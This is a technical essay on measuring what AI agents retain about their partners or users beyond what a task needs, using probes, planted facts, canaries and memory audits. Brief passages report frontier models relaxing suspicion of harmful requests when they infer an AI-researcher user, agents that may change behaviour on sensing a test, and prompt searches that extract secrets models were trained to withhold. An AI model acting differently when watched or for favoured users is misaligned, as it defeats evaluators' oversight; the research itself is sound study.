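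$$I(M;Z) \ge H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(Z \mid M)}\right]$$

The last term is the probe's average loss. Suppose half of all partners are fast, and the probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.47 bits, so the memory holds at least 0.53 bits about speed, though a better probe might find more.

The third step is easy to skip, but if the same partners appear in training and testing, the probe can learn to recognise each one, perhaps from its usual route through the kitchen, and associate it with a speed. The probe would then score well even if the agent's state didn't represent speed in general.

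### Partner speed in Overcooked

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* applies this method to recurrent agents in Overcooked. The partner works on one of two subtasks at a time, putting ingredients in the pot or serving soup. It has a separate speed for each, set by how many time steps it must wait between actions. The agent is not told these speeds, and its only training signal comes from cooking and delivering soup.

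The researchers trained agents under three conditions:

- **Control:** the agent trains with many partners and decides which subtask its partner works on.
- **No control:** the agent trains with many partners but can't choose their subtask.
- **Single partner:** the agent trains with one partner whose speeds never change.

They then recorded each kind of agent with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, with 20 episodes for every combination, or 4,600 episodes per condition. Separate linear probes predicted the partner's speed at each subtask.

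At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions as the agents saw more of their partners. It was highest for agents with control, lower for single-partner agents and lowest for agents without control.

The agents with control also seem to have used what they knew, since they gave each partner more time on the subtask it was faster at. In a separate experiment, the researchers reversed the partner's two speeds halfway through an episode. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner to the other subtask.

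### Is the remainder surplus?

Knowing a partner's speed may have helped even the agents without control, which had no subtasks to assign. An agent whose partner is slow at serving can serve the soup itself, so what these agents knew about speed may not be surplus.

We could test whether the task requires knowledge of the partner's speed by training a partner-blind agent and a privileged agent without control. If training worked properly and both delivered equally many soups, the task would not require that knowledge. The study doesn't include this comparison, but when the researchers made the agent faster than in the main experiments, it learned a policy that didn't depend on its partner's speeds. If a probe could still decode speed from that agent, and its policy earned about as much as any policy could, there would be a much stronger case that the agent knows more about its partner than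 the task requires.

The single-partner agents are more puzzling because their states revealed more about partner speed than those of the agents without control, even though they had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. Whether this information is surplus depends on the reference policy. If the task is to work with the one training partner, there is nothing to learn about speed, so this information is surplus. If the task is to work well with all 46 partners, knowing their speeds is useful, and the agent has some of the information it needs even if it never learned to use it. A trait can be readable from an agent's state even if training never rewarded the agent for tracking it.

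The way the data was split also makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers split it by random seed, training the probes on 16 of each partner's 20 episodes and testing them on the other 4, so the probes had already seen every partner in the test. This matters less than it usually would because the partners differ only in their two speeds, so recognising a partner amounts to recognising its speeds. But the test doesn't show that the probes would work for a new combination of speeds.

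A bigger problem is that the probes used the average of all the agent's hidden states up to a given time, which can reveal a partner's speed even when no single state contains it. Suppose half of all partners move on every second step, the other half move on every tenth, and each hidden state reflects only whether the partner has just moved. A single state then carries about 0.15 bits of information about the partner's speed, but a probe on the average over 100 steps would identify the speed almost perfectly, even though the agent remembers almost nothing about its partner. Probing only the latest hidden state would avoid this.

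The comparison with random numbers is also weak, because it shows only how well a probe can do by learning which speeds are common. An untrained network run on the same episodes would show how much information any network carries just from processing them.

### Conditioning on what the task requires

Even a flawless probe for speed would measure everything the agent holds about speed, including what it needs. To isolate the surplus, we can adapt a method that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for language models. They wanted to know what a network's internal representation $\phi(X)$ of an input $X$ adds to a simpler baseline $B$. The usual approach trains one probe on each and compares their performance:

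$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

This penalises the representation for anything it lacks that the baseline has. For example, a word's identity usually determines whether it is a noun or a verb. A representation that identified only the exceptions would look worse than the baseline, although it contains exactly what the baseline is missing. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes:

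$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The square brackets join two lists of numbers, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros that stands in for the missing representation.

The conditional method can lead to different conclusions. In ELMo, an older language model, the usual method gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech in one layer and 0.16 in the next, while the conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the two layers was information that the word itself already provided.

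To measure surplus, we use the agent's memory as the representation and replace the baseline with a summary of what the task requires the agent to know, such as the partner's class. In the side-and-colour game, the baseline is the side and the probes predict the colour. If the agent stores both traits, the probe that sees its memory has a loss of 0 bits. The probe that sees only the side has a loss of 1 bit when the traits are independent and 0.469 bits when they are 90% correlated. In both populations, the difference between the two probes' losses matches the exact surplus formula.

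In a kitchen where nobody can compute the classes, the baseline can be the internal state of a reference agent, such as the smallest agent that earns the same reward. The researcher should run the reference agent's network on the recorded episodes of the agent under study, so that both have the same evidence about each partner. If the reference agent also holds surplus information, the method won't count that information as surplus in the agent under study, so the result may be too low.

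### Two probes, two errors

An ordinary probe can only understate what a memory holds, apart from sampling error. A conditional probe can also overstate it, because the result is a difference between two imperfect estimates. Let $e_B$ be the extra loss of the baseline probe compared with the best possible predictor, and $e_{BM}$ the extra loss of the probe that also sees the memory. For a trait $Y$, the estimated surplus is

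$$I(M;Y \mid B) + e_B - e_{BM}$$

A weak baseline probe therefore inflates the surplus. Suppose the traits are 90% correlated and the agent stores only the side, so its true surplus is 0. The baseline is a reference agent's state that also contains the side, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. The baseline probe can then predict the colour no better than chance, so its loss is 1 bit. The probe on the agent's memory uses the side to predict the colour, with a loss of 0.469 bits. The measured surplus is the difference, 0.531 bits.

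To check for this error, we suggest replacing the agent's memory with a re-encoded copy of the baseline, such as the baseline passed through a small random network, and running the method again. The copy contains no new information, so any gain on the test partners beyond sampling error means the baseline probe is too weak.

Errors in the other probe can hide a surplus. For example, the agent that remembers only whether its partner's side and colour match has a surplus of 1 bit when the two traits are independent. A linear probe that predicts colour from the side and this memory would give a surplus of 0, because it adds up their separate contributions and neither reveals anything about colour on its own. Training a separate probe for each side solves the problem, since a match always means red among partners who keep left.

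These examples show that the result depends on the type of probe. Hewitt and colleagues make this explicit by measuring *V-information*, where V is the set of predictors the researcher allows. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes.

Linear probes have an advantage over mutual information when a network's hidden state preserves its entire history. A probe can often distinguish an agent that has worked out its partner's speed from one that merely stores every observation in scrambled form, which mutual information can't do. However, a low probe score, unlike low mutual information, doesn't show how much a more sophisticated probe could recover.

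### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe's score also depends on how much information there was to find. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score a declared set of simple inputs allows, the *ceiling* is the score the full input allows, and the *headroom* is the gap between them.

Garg defines these for $R^2$, the share of a target's variance that a predictor explains. For a target $T$, simple inputs $O$ and full input $I$, the floor and ceiling are

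$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

If a probe of the network's internal state $H$ scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

Suppose we probe a chef's state for the number of time steps its partner needs to reach the serving counter. The simple input is the partner's distance from the counter, and the full input is everything the chef has seen, from which it can infer the partner's speed. Headroom can vanish in two ways:

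- **Weak target sensitivity:** the target hardly depends on the hidden variable. If every partner is already beside the counter, speed makes little difference, and the floor rises to the ceiling.
- **Weak identification:** the input hardly reveals the hidden variable. If the chef has just met its partner, it can't know the speed, and the ceiling falls to the floor.

In both cases, a probe score says almost nothing about whether the chef has inferred its partner's speed.

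Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The results differ because of sampling error, which each study reports, and because the true effects differ between studies by an amount the network has to infer. Both determine how much weight each study should get. Garg probed the networks for the logarithm of the total weight and used the reported sampling errors as the simple input. Garg then gave the networks data in which sampling error mattered much more than in training.

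| | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but its ceiling fell too, because the shifted data contained less information about the differences between studies. The network recovered about the same share of what was available, so the lower score doesn't mean that its internal state had become less informative. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here, because the gain from adding the internal state to the reported sampling errors roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31.

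The Overcooked comparison lacks such a ceiling. In the condition without control, the researchers switched the partner's subtask halfway through each test episode. If the partner did only one subtask before the switch, the agent had no evidence until then of its speed at the other. Some of the difference between agents with and without control may therefore come from what they observed rather than what they retained. A strong predictor trained on the recorded observations would show how much of the difference comes from the observations.

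Which figure to report depends on the question. If partners reveal less about themselves, the agent holds fewer bits about them, and the surplus in bits correctly reflects that. The share of headroom is more useful for testing whether one agent retains more of what it sees than another.

The share is also sensitive to errors in the floor and ceiling. With a probe score of 0.6, a floor of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is 50%. Underestimating the floor as 0.2 raises it to 57%, and underestimating the ceiling as 0.8 raises it to 60%. The formula also scores the internal state alone, so a network gets a lower share if it discards simple inputs. Garg therefore gives a second version that combines the internal state with those inputs, as Hewitt and colleagues' method does.

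### What a user's wording gives away

Garg applied the same idea to a well-known claim about language models. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of Llama-2-Chat-13B. These probes had an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98 when a prompt first asked the model about the user. A second set, applied at the end of the user's message, scored 0.91 to 0.96. These scores looked like good evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user.

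The training conversations were synthetic, with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat playing users with assigned attributes. To set a floor for comparison, Garg trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Wording alone | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
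|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A classifier that sees only the wording of the conversations predicts user traits about as accurately as the probes do. It is almost as accurate when given only the user's messages, so the clues come from the users rather than the assistant's replies. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays a teenager or a wealthy user.

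These results undermine the claim that the probes' accuracy shows the model inferring who its user is. The model may still make such inferences, but the role-played users revealed who they were so clearly that there was almost no room to detect any.

The results also don't show that the model holds no surplus information. Garg's floor is what the text reveals, while surplus depends on what the task requires. Suppose a user who wants help with a spreadsheet mentions their retirement party. The model's internal state may reveal the user's age group, which the task doesn't require. That information is surplus even though a word counter could have found it too. To measure that surplus, the baseline would have to contain only what the task requires.

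A language-model agent's context window is part of its memory, so the agent holds everything the conversation reveals for as long as the conversation stays in the window. A probe tests whether the network has also put a trait into a form that a simple predictor can use.

### Newer probes of language models

Researchers have since tried to separate users' traits from their writing style. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticise the role-played conversations for mixing users' attributes with stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each simulated user writes an introduction, which sometimes states a trait, and then asks for advice over six more rounds. The researchers trained probes on the introductions alone and included a "no information" answer for users who stated no trait.

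In some conversations, the user stated a trait and then discussed only neutral topics, such as bread or watching movies. In Llama 3.1, the probes still identified each type of trait with over 90% accuracy after six rounds. In OLMo 2, accuracy for age fell to 67%. The user's statement of the trait was still in the context window, so the ceiling was 1 throughout. The drop therefore reflects a change in the model's internal state, since the available evidence stayed the same.

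But to take each reading, the researchers inserted a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. This may prompt the model to look back for the answer, so the probe may show what the model can retrieve when asked rather than what it tracks while recommending bread. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has the same limitation. Its users mention one fact about themselves, such as lifting weights, and the model then fills in an encyclopedia-style box with fields such as gender and religion. A researcher measuring surplus should save the internal state during the ordinary task, before any question about the user.

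Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that stereotyped topics led all three models to infer traits that users had never mentioned. For some groups, the inference persisted even when the user had stated the opposite. For example, a model could infer that a man who discussed clothing design was a woman. Counting bits can miss such inferences. If men and women in the sample are equally likely to mention clothing design, the model's guess carries no information about gender, and its surplus about gender is 0. The user may still object to the guess and to its effect on the answers.

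One response is to label each internal state with the model's belief about the user instead of the user's true trait. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked three models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations and trained probes to predict the models' answers. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education, trust in AI and whether the user's intentions were benign. For comparison, they trained other probes on artificial prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. They scored both sets of probes with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every possible answer equal weight.

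| Probe trained on | Score on explicit clues | Score on real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit clues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Real conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

A probe that is nearly perfect on artificial clues can therefore miss most of what a model has inferred about real users. The drop in performance may be partly due to the labels, which come from the clue in the artificial test and from the model's own answers in the test on real users. Still, if a probe trained on made-up users finds little in real conversations, a researcher cannot conclude that the model inferred little.

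However, belief labels show what the model would say about a user, which may be wrong or merely a default, so they do not measure surplus. Averaged over all conversations, the models' internal states corresponded to a male, European, middle-income user with benign intentions. A model that applied this profile to every user would hold no information about any particular user.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared models' internal states directly. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, with demographic clues in only one of each pair, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the clue. They then asked five models for movie recommendations. The more a clue changed a model's internal state, the more it tended to change the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The relationship was weak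 where clues barely affected the recommendations. Yan and colleagues also note that being able to read a trait with a probe doesn't show that the trait influences the answer.

Probes trained on users' actual tastes have been less successful. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a model that represents users through written profiles. A linear probe of the model's internal state identified the genre each user reviewed most with 45% accuracy, while always answering "romance" would have scored 53%. The profiles formed clear groups inside the model, but these followed the profiles' vocabulary rather than the users' tastes.

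Traits are also harder to read when an agent has several partners, because it may store the same trait in more than one way. In an example from *Slot Machines* (2026), a text calls Alice tall and then describes Bob. The model may represent Alice's height both where the text describes her and where it describes Bob, using a different code in each place. The researchers therefore trained several linear classifiers together with a component that chooses between them for each person and position. A single linear probe could miss a trait stored in another code, so failing to find a trait for one partner in a group is particularly weak evidence that the agent hasn't represented it.

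A probe needs access to a model's internal state, so the probes of user traits described here used open-weight models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can study the strongest closed models only through their behaviour. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that some of these models respond differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. For instance, they can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests or report less confidence about their own behaviour. Such tests miss anything a model knows about its user but doesn't act on.

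## Testing retention with planted facts

It was hard to tell whether an Overcooked agent's knowledge of its partner's speed was surplus, because that depended on how speed affected the best way to play. A researcher can avoid having to compute an optimal policy by planting a fact that can't matter to the task. Suppose the partner mentions its locker code, which the researcher drew at random from 16 possible codes. The code affects neither the partner's behaviour nor the reward, so the same policies are best whatever the code is. The task therefore requires 0 bits about the code, and anything the agent retains about it is surplus.

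The locker code is a *planted fact*. Let $F$ be the planted fact, $M$ the agent's memory and $C(Z)$ the partner's class. The draw is independent of the class, so knowing the class alone says nothing about the code. It may still help somebody who is reading the memory, which gives

$$I(M;F \mid C(Z)) \ge I(M;F)$$

If we count the code as one of the partner's traits, the left side is one term in the chain-rule expansion of the agent's surplus. The other terms can't be negative, so the bits the memory holds about the code are a lower bound on the whole surplus.

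The necessary amount is zero only for the declared task. It could be higher if the reference policy covers future requests about lockers. It could also be higher if the agent's training included such questions, so the test questions need to stay out of training.

### Running the test

1. **Draw the fact.** The researcher chooses a format with a known number of equally likely values and draws a new value for every episode, independently of everything else. For an agent that doesn't use language, the fact could be the colour of a hat that the partner wears only at the start.
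2. **Reveal it in passing.** The partner mentions the fact once, in the middle of other business. The simulated users in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) follow similar rules. They reveal each personal fact at most once, keep its exact value and never recite facts as a list. Those users bring up a fact only where it helps the conversation, however, and a planted fact shouldn't help.
3. **Let the task continue.** The agent should go on to make choices that depend on its partner, so that it has something useful to remember as well.
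4. **Remove the original text.** Only what the agent itself carried forward should remain, such as a summary, its notes or a hidden state.
5. **Test for the fact.** The researcher tests a fresh copy of the memory each time, because one question about lockers may make the agent treat lockers as important from then on.

The fourth step matters because an agent can simply reread a fact that is still in its context window. The text is usually replaced with a summary, which can preserve many of the facts. In *LANTERN* (2026), a language model summarised the first half of 94 conversations, except for the last four messages before the cut, and 63% of 1,894 facts were still recoverable. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) repeated the summarising three times, with new conversation in between, and 62% of semantic knowledge survived but only 32% of facts about particular events. These facts weren't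 chosen to be irrelevant, so the percentages don't measure surplus, but they do show that the result will depend on how many summaries come between the fact and the test. The second study also trained a model's weights on its past conversations, which preserved 78% of the facts about events, so deleting the text is not enough with a system like that.

There are four ways to carry out the last step.

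| Test | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | asks for the partner's code | the agent may know the code and decline to give it |
| Forced choice | lists all 16 codes and requires one | guesses look the same as memories |
| Probe | trains a predictor on the internal state | the probe may be too simple to read the code |
| Later behaviour | offers a choice that the fact could sway | the agent may hold the fact without using it |

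*Keep It InMind* (2026) tests retention through both a direct question and later behaviour. A user mentions a personal fact, such as a pregnancy, and later asks about a seemingly unrelated product or plan. A good assistant takes the fact into account, although the second message shares no content words with the first. A locker code has no such proper use, so the researcher has to look for a statistical bias in the agent's choices. For example, the agent could make up a code for a shared cupboard. If it picks its partner's code more often than the one time in 16 expected by chance, it has retained something.

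Planted facts also avoid two problems with probing natural traits. The code is redrawn every episode, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the partner. And nothing else in the conversation correlates with the code, so the probe's baseline accuracy is exactly chance.

### Three comparisons

Some partners should have a code that exists only in the researcher's records. The agent never sees these codes, so its answers should be right one time in 16. If it does better, the codes are guessable or the set-up reveals them.

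The researcher should also ask about one partner while the agent has its memory of another. An agent that still gives the code in its memory has retained the code without tying it to a person. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) swapped notes this way, testing users' document preferences, such as filename and date format. Agents satisfied 76–95% of the checks with the right user's notes, 21–33% with another user's notes, and 8–9% with no notes. Comparing the right user's notes only with no notes would have overstated how much the agents' success depended on having notes on the right user.

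The most informative comparison is with a task-relevant fact of equal salience. For example, the partner might mention just as offhandedly which of 16 shelves it restocks, which the agent needs to know. If the agent recalls the shelf 95% of the time and the locker code 60% of the time, its memory is selective but still keeps a good deal it doesn't need. If it recalls both 60% of the time, it isn't selecting. If it recalls neither, its low score for the locker code shows only that its memory is poor or the test doesn't work. The best way to match salience is to keep the sentence the same and change the task, so that half of the agents need the locker code and the other half need the shelf.

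### From recall to bits

Suppose there are $k$ equally likely codes, the agent answers wrongly with probability $p$, and its errors are spread evenly over the other codes. Its answers then carry

$$\log_2 k - h(p) - p \log_2 (k-1)$$

bits about the code. With 16 codes and 60% correct recall, this is $4 - 0.97 - 1.56 \approx 1.47$ bits. An agent that has retained nothing is right 6.25% of the time, which gives 0 bits.

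| Correct recall | Bits retained, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 6.25% (chance) | 0 |
| 20% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 1.47 |
| 80% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 3.14 |
| 100% | 4 |

At 60% recall, the agent's answers carry at least 1.47 bits, because errors are least informative when they are evenly spread, by Fano's inequality. If every wrong answer were the next code on the list after the correct one, the answers would carry 3.03 bits.

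Forced guessing also loses information. An agent that knows the code in 57% of episodes and guesses in the rest is right 60% of the time. If it could say when it doesn't know, its answers would carry 2.29 bits. The researcher should therefore ask for a confidence rating or, better, a probability for each code.

The result also depends on the fact's format. Correct recall of 60% corresponds to 0.03 bits for a fact with two possible values and 7 bits for a code with 10,000, so agents should be compared using the same format. Comparisons also need many episodes. With 100 episodes, the margin of error around 60% is about ten percentage points either way, which is a range of 1.05 to 1.95 bits for a fact with 16 possible values.

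### Canaries and exposure

The method comes from research on what language models memorise in training. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) inserted random sequences, called *canaries*, into training data and measured how strongly the trained model favoured them. Their reasoning, like ours, is that a random sequence can't help the model predict anything else, so memorising it is unintended by definition.

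A model's probability for the canary means little on its own, because some sentences are likely whether or not the model has seen them. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the canary with all the sequences they could have inserted but didn't. The canary's *rank* is its position when all the candidates are sorted from most to least likely. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

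In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The trained model gave this number the highest probability of the billion nine-digit numbers, so its rank was 1 and its exposure was the maximum, about 30. Yet the model's most likely first digit was 0, not 2. Somebody who completed the sentence by taking the most likely digit at each step would therefore have got a different number and wrongly concluded that the model hadn't memorised this one.

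We can measure the exposure of a partner's locker code by ranking all 16 possible codes by the probability the agent gives them. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 4, and if it ranks fourth, its exposure is 2. Unlike mutual information, exposure does not average 0 when the agent has retained nothing. The true code is then equally likely to have any rank, so its average exposure is 1.23. We should therefore use the exposure of codes the agent never saw as the baseline.

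Good performance didn't determine how much a model memorised. Two ways of training the same model led to nearly identical accuracy but very different exposure, just as two agents can earn the same reward with different surpluses. Models also memorised without being trained for too long. In one test, exposure peaked at about the point where the model predicted new text best. Repetition strongly affected memorisation. A translation model fully memorised a canary after four insertions. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, even 10,000 insertions among billions of word sequences raised exposure only to 10, and very rare canaries left no measurable trace.

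Those canaries test what a model's weights retain from training, while a fact planted about a partner tests what an agent retains over an interaction. Comparing the planted item with unused candidates works for both.

### When a planted secret does not come out

An agent may still retain a fact that it fails to recall. The best evidence comes from Feng and Stiller's *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026). They trained language models on made-up 16-character secrets, then trained the models to refuse to reveal them. They ran the same 4,096 prompts on each of 48 combinations of secret and model, so they knew exactly which of those prompts produced the secret. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt produced it. Sixteen checks on models that had not been trained on the secrets found none of them.

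An auditor who tried 256 of these prompts at random would be expected to miss the secret in 41% of the 30 leaking cases. In 13 of those cases, at most seven of the 4,096 prompts revealed it. If only one did, the auditor would need to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it. In a separate, larger test, a search had still not recovered an average of 82% of secrets after 16 queries and 51% after 256. That search also recovered one secret that none of the 4,096 prompts had revealed when run one at a time, so even trying every prompt on the list can miss a secret. Feng and Stiller note that they didn't measure whether models that passed still retained the secret.

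These models had learned to refuse, so a chef without that training may be easier to test, but the same problem arises with any assistant that is cautious about personal data. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a team a private document, such as an adoption certificate, while the whole team worked on a general question that didn't require it. Another agent kept asking for information for up to ten rounds. With Llama-3.1-70B and every agent connected to every other, 25–30% of the private items reached the asking agent, compared with 4–5% for GPT-4o. Times and places leaked most often, and social security and credit card numbers almost never did.

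These figures measure leakage rather than retention. In a ring of six Llama agents, 29% of the items leaked when the two agents were neighbours and 6% when they were opposite each other, although the first agent had received the same document in both cases. The agents also wrote short notes on what to keep for later rounds. Searching those notes for the private items would come closer to measuring retention.

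Leak tests can also overestimate retention by counting text that is still in the agent's prompt. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for protecting private examples in a prompt. A canary was inserted half the time, and the test was to tell from the output whether it was there, so 50% accuracy means no leakage. A guess that is right 75% of the time, with both kinds of error equally common, carries 0.19 bits about whether the canary was present. One defence reduced accuracy to near chance for a broad request for private content, but a test aimed at the canary still reached full leakage. Any inserted canary remained in the prompt during the test, so these results measure how well a system conceals text it still has, not what it would retain after the text was removed.

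### Choosing facts that give a fair answer

Odd facts are easy to detect but may be unusually memorable. Carlini and colleagues recommend highly unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and ordinary ones for estimating something closer to the average. Choi and colleagues compared random strings of letters and digits, rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". Random strings generally worked best, but results also varied with the model and the form of the question. A researcher who plants only random strings may therefore overestimate how much an agent retains from users' ordinary remarks.

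*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact values first and keep the gist. For example, an assistant's summary might drop a locker code but keep the fact that the user swims before work. It therefore makes sense to plant several kinds of fact, such as a code, a pet's name and a hobby, and to report retention separately for each.

The planted facts should also look real. Wang and colleagues avoided example.com addresses and 555 phone numbers because a capable agent can infer from such placeholders that it is in a test. An agent that suspects a test may deliberately save the fact or avoid saving it.

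A direct question also signals to the agent that the fact matters. If the researcher asks it before removing the text, the agent may copy the fact into its summary because of the question. A question asked afterwards can still prompt the agent to search notes it would otherwise never have opened. The fact was in its memory either way, but a probe or a behavioural test gives a better idea of whether the agent was using it.

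Planting more facts raises the lower bound on surplus. Planted facts are drawn independently, so we can add up their bits, whereas the figures for natural traits may overlap. If an agent recalls each of ten such codes 60% of the time, it has at least 14.7 bits of surplus. However, a partner who mentions ten codes in a conversation is no longer mentioning them in passing, and retaining some codes may keep the agent from retaining others.

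Planted facts measure how readily an agent retains irrelevant things it has been told. However many are used, they can't measure everything an agent knows about its partner, because it may infer much of that from how the partner acts. For example, an agent could forget every locker code it was told and still work out that its partner is tired or left-handed.

### Has anybody done this with partners?

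As of December 2026, no published study seems to have planted random facts about a partner to measure surplus partner modelling. The closest is by Wang and colleagues, who made up users with private facts and put those facts in files, such as a half-completed loan application, where agents would be doing unrelated programming work. The study tested privacy, and its main result concerns facts that ended up in memory that other users could read. With the researchers' own memory system, at most 0.02% of checks found such a fact there.

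A surplus measurement would count how many planted facts about a user end up in the memory the agent keeps for that user. It would also have to account for facts the agent never saw, because agents using that system opened a planted file in only 11–26% of attempts. If the agent opened the file in 20% of attempts and stored a fact from it in 5% of attempts, the retention rate would be 25%. The design would still need a task-relevant fact in the same files for comparison.

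Two other studies each have part of the design. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) examines what language-model agents remember about one another under controlled conditions, but the memories concern which peers were useful, which is relevant to the task. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* probes agents in a simulated kitchen for information about a partner's speed, which may also be relevant to the task. Giving the partner a random hat colour would be a simple addition, and the same probes could test whether the agent remembered it.

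## Agents that keep written notes about partners

A recurrent network's hidden state is a list of numbers, so researchers need probes to find out what it holds about a partner. A language-model agent that works with somebody over many sessions usually keeps part of its memory as text outside the model. Du describes several ways of doing this, which most systems combine:

- **Full logs** keep every message and action word for word.
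- **Summaries** condense older conversation, often repeatedly. An instruction the user gave once on Monday may be gone by the third summary.
- **Extracted facts** are short statements, such as a preferred date format, that the model distils from several conversations.

When a new request arrives, a retrieval step selects which stored text enters the model's context window. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes simpler assistants that insert every stored fact about the user at the start of each conversation.

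Researchers can read an agent's written notes directly, which makes measurement easier. But text takes so little space that an agent can keep a complete log, which contains nearly everything its partner revealed. As with hidden states that preserve the whole history, we then can't use the surplus to distinguish agents that have seen the same things, even if one never opens its log and the other quotes from it in every email. To tell them apart, we have to measure what each agent does with its log.

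### Stored, retrieved and used

For a request $q$, let $R_q$ be the text that the agent retrieves and $Y_q$ its output, including any actions. Let $C_q(Z)$ be what the request requires the agent to know about the partner's traits $Z$. There is a surplus at each stage:

$$I(M;Z \mid C_q(Z)) \;\ge\; I(R_q;Z \mid C_q(Z)) \;\ge\; I(Y_q;Z \mid C_q(Z))$$

The order follows from the data processing inequality, provided the agent has no other source of information about the partner, such as the wording of the request.

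For example, an assistant might have stored ten independent yes-or-no facts about a user, each equally likely to be true or false. The user asks it to book a restaurant table. It needs to know whether the user has a nut allergy and whether they use a wheelchair. It retrieves both facts, along with whether the user is divorced and whether they are looking for a new job. Its message to the restaurant covers the allergy, the wheelchair and the divorce.

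| Stage | Bits held | Needed bits held | Surplus | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Retrieved | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieved, but with favourite colour instead of wheelchair | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

As before, subtracting the bits needed from the bits held would hide the shortfall in the last row. The table is also accurate only if the assistant's choice of which facts to record doesn't depend on their values. If it writes a note about divorce only for divorced users, a missing note reveals that the user isn't divorced.

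An assistant's output can depend on a stored fact without stating it. For example, an assistant might ask for a table for one because it knows about the user's divorce. To detect this, a researcher can change one stored fact, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs over many runs. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), which tests whether assistants bring up sensitive facts without good reason, similarly compares each response with one the assistant gives without any memory.

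### What the stores contain

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

The list of notes that a commercial assistant shows its user may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five assistants using two invented people with 83 attributes each. The researchers mentioned these attributes during ordinary tasks, never asked the assistant to remember them, and then deleted the chat history. ChatGPT still had 81% of the attributes and Claude 31%. On average across the five assistants, direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible list did. The researchers then deleted the remaining memory too and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still gave the correct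 value in 27% of its answers to direct questions, while Gemini never did.

The visible notes therefore give only a lower bound on what such a product has stored. These figures don't measure surplus knowledge, though, because some of the attributes could help with later tasks.

*MemAudit* (2026) comes closer to a measurement we could use. It tests how much of a simulated user's profile can be reconstructed from an assistant's memory, using five memory systems and 50 users with 31 attributes each. It treats fuller reconstruction as progress. Scoring only the attributes that the declared tasks don't need would estimate how much unneeded information about the user the memory holds.

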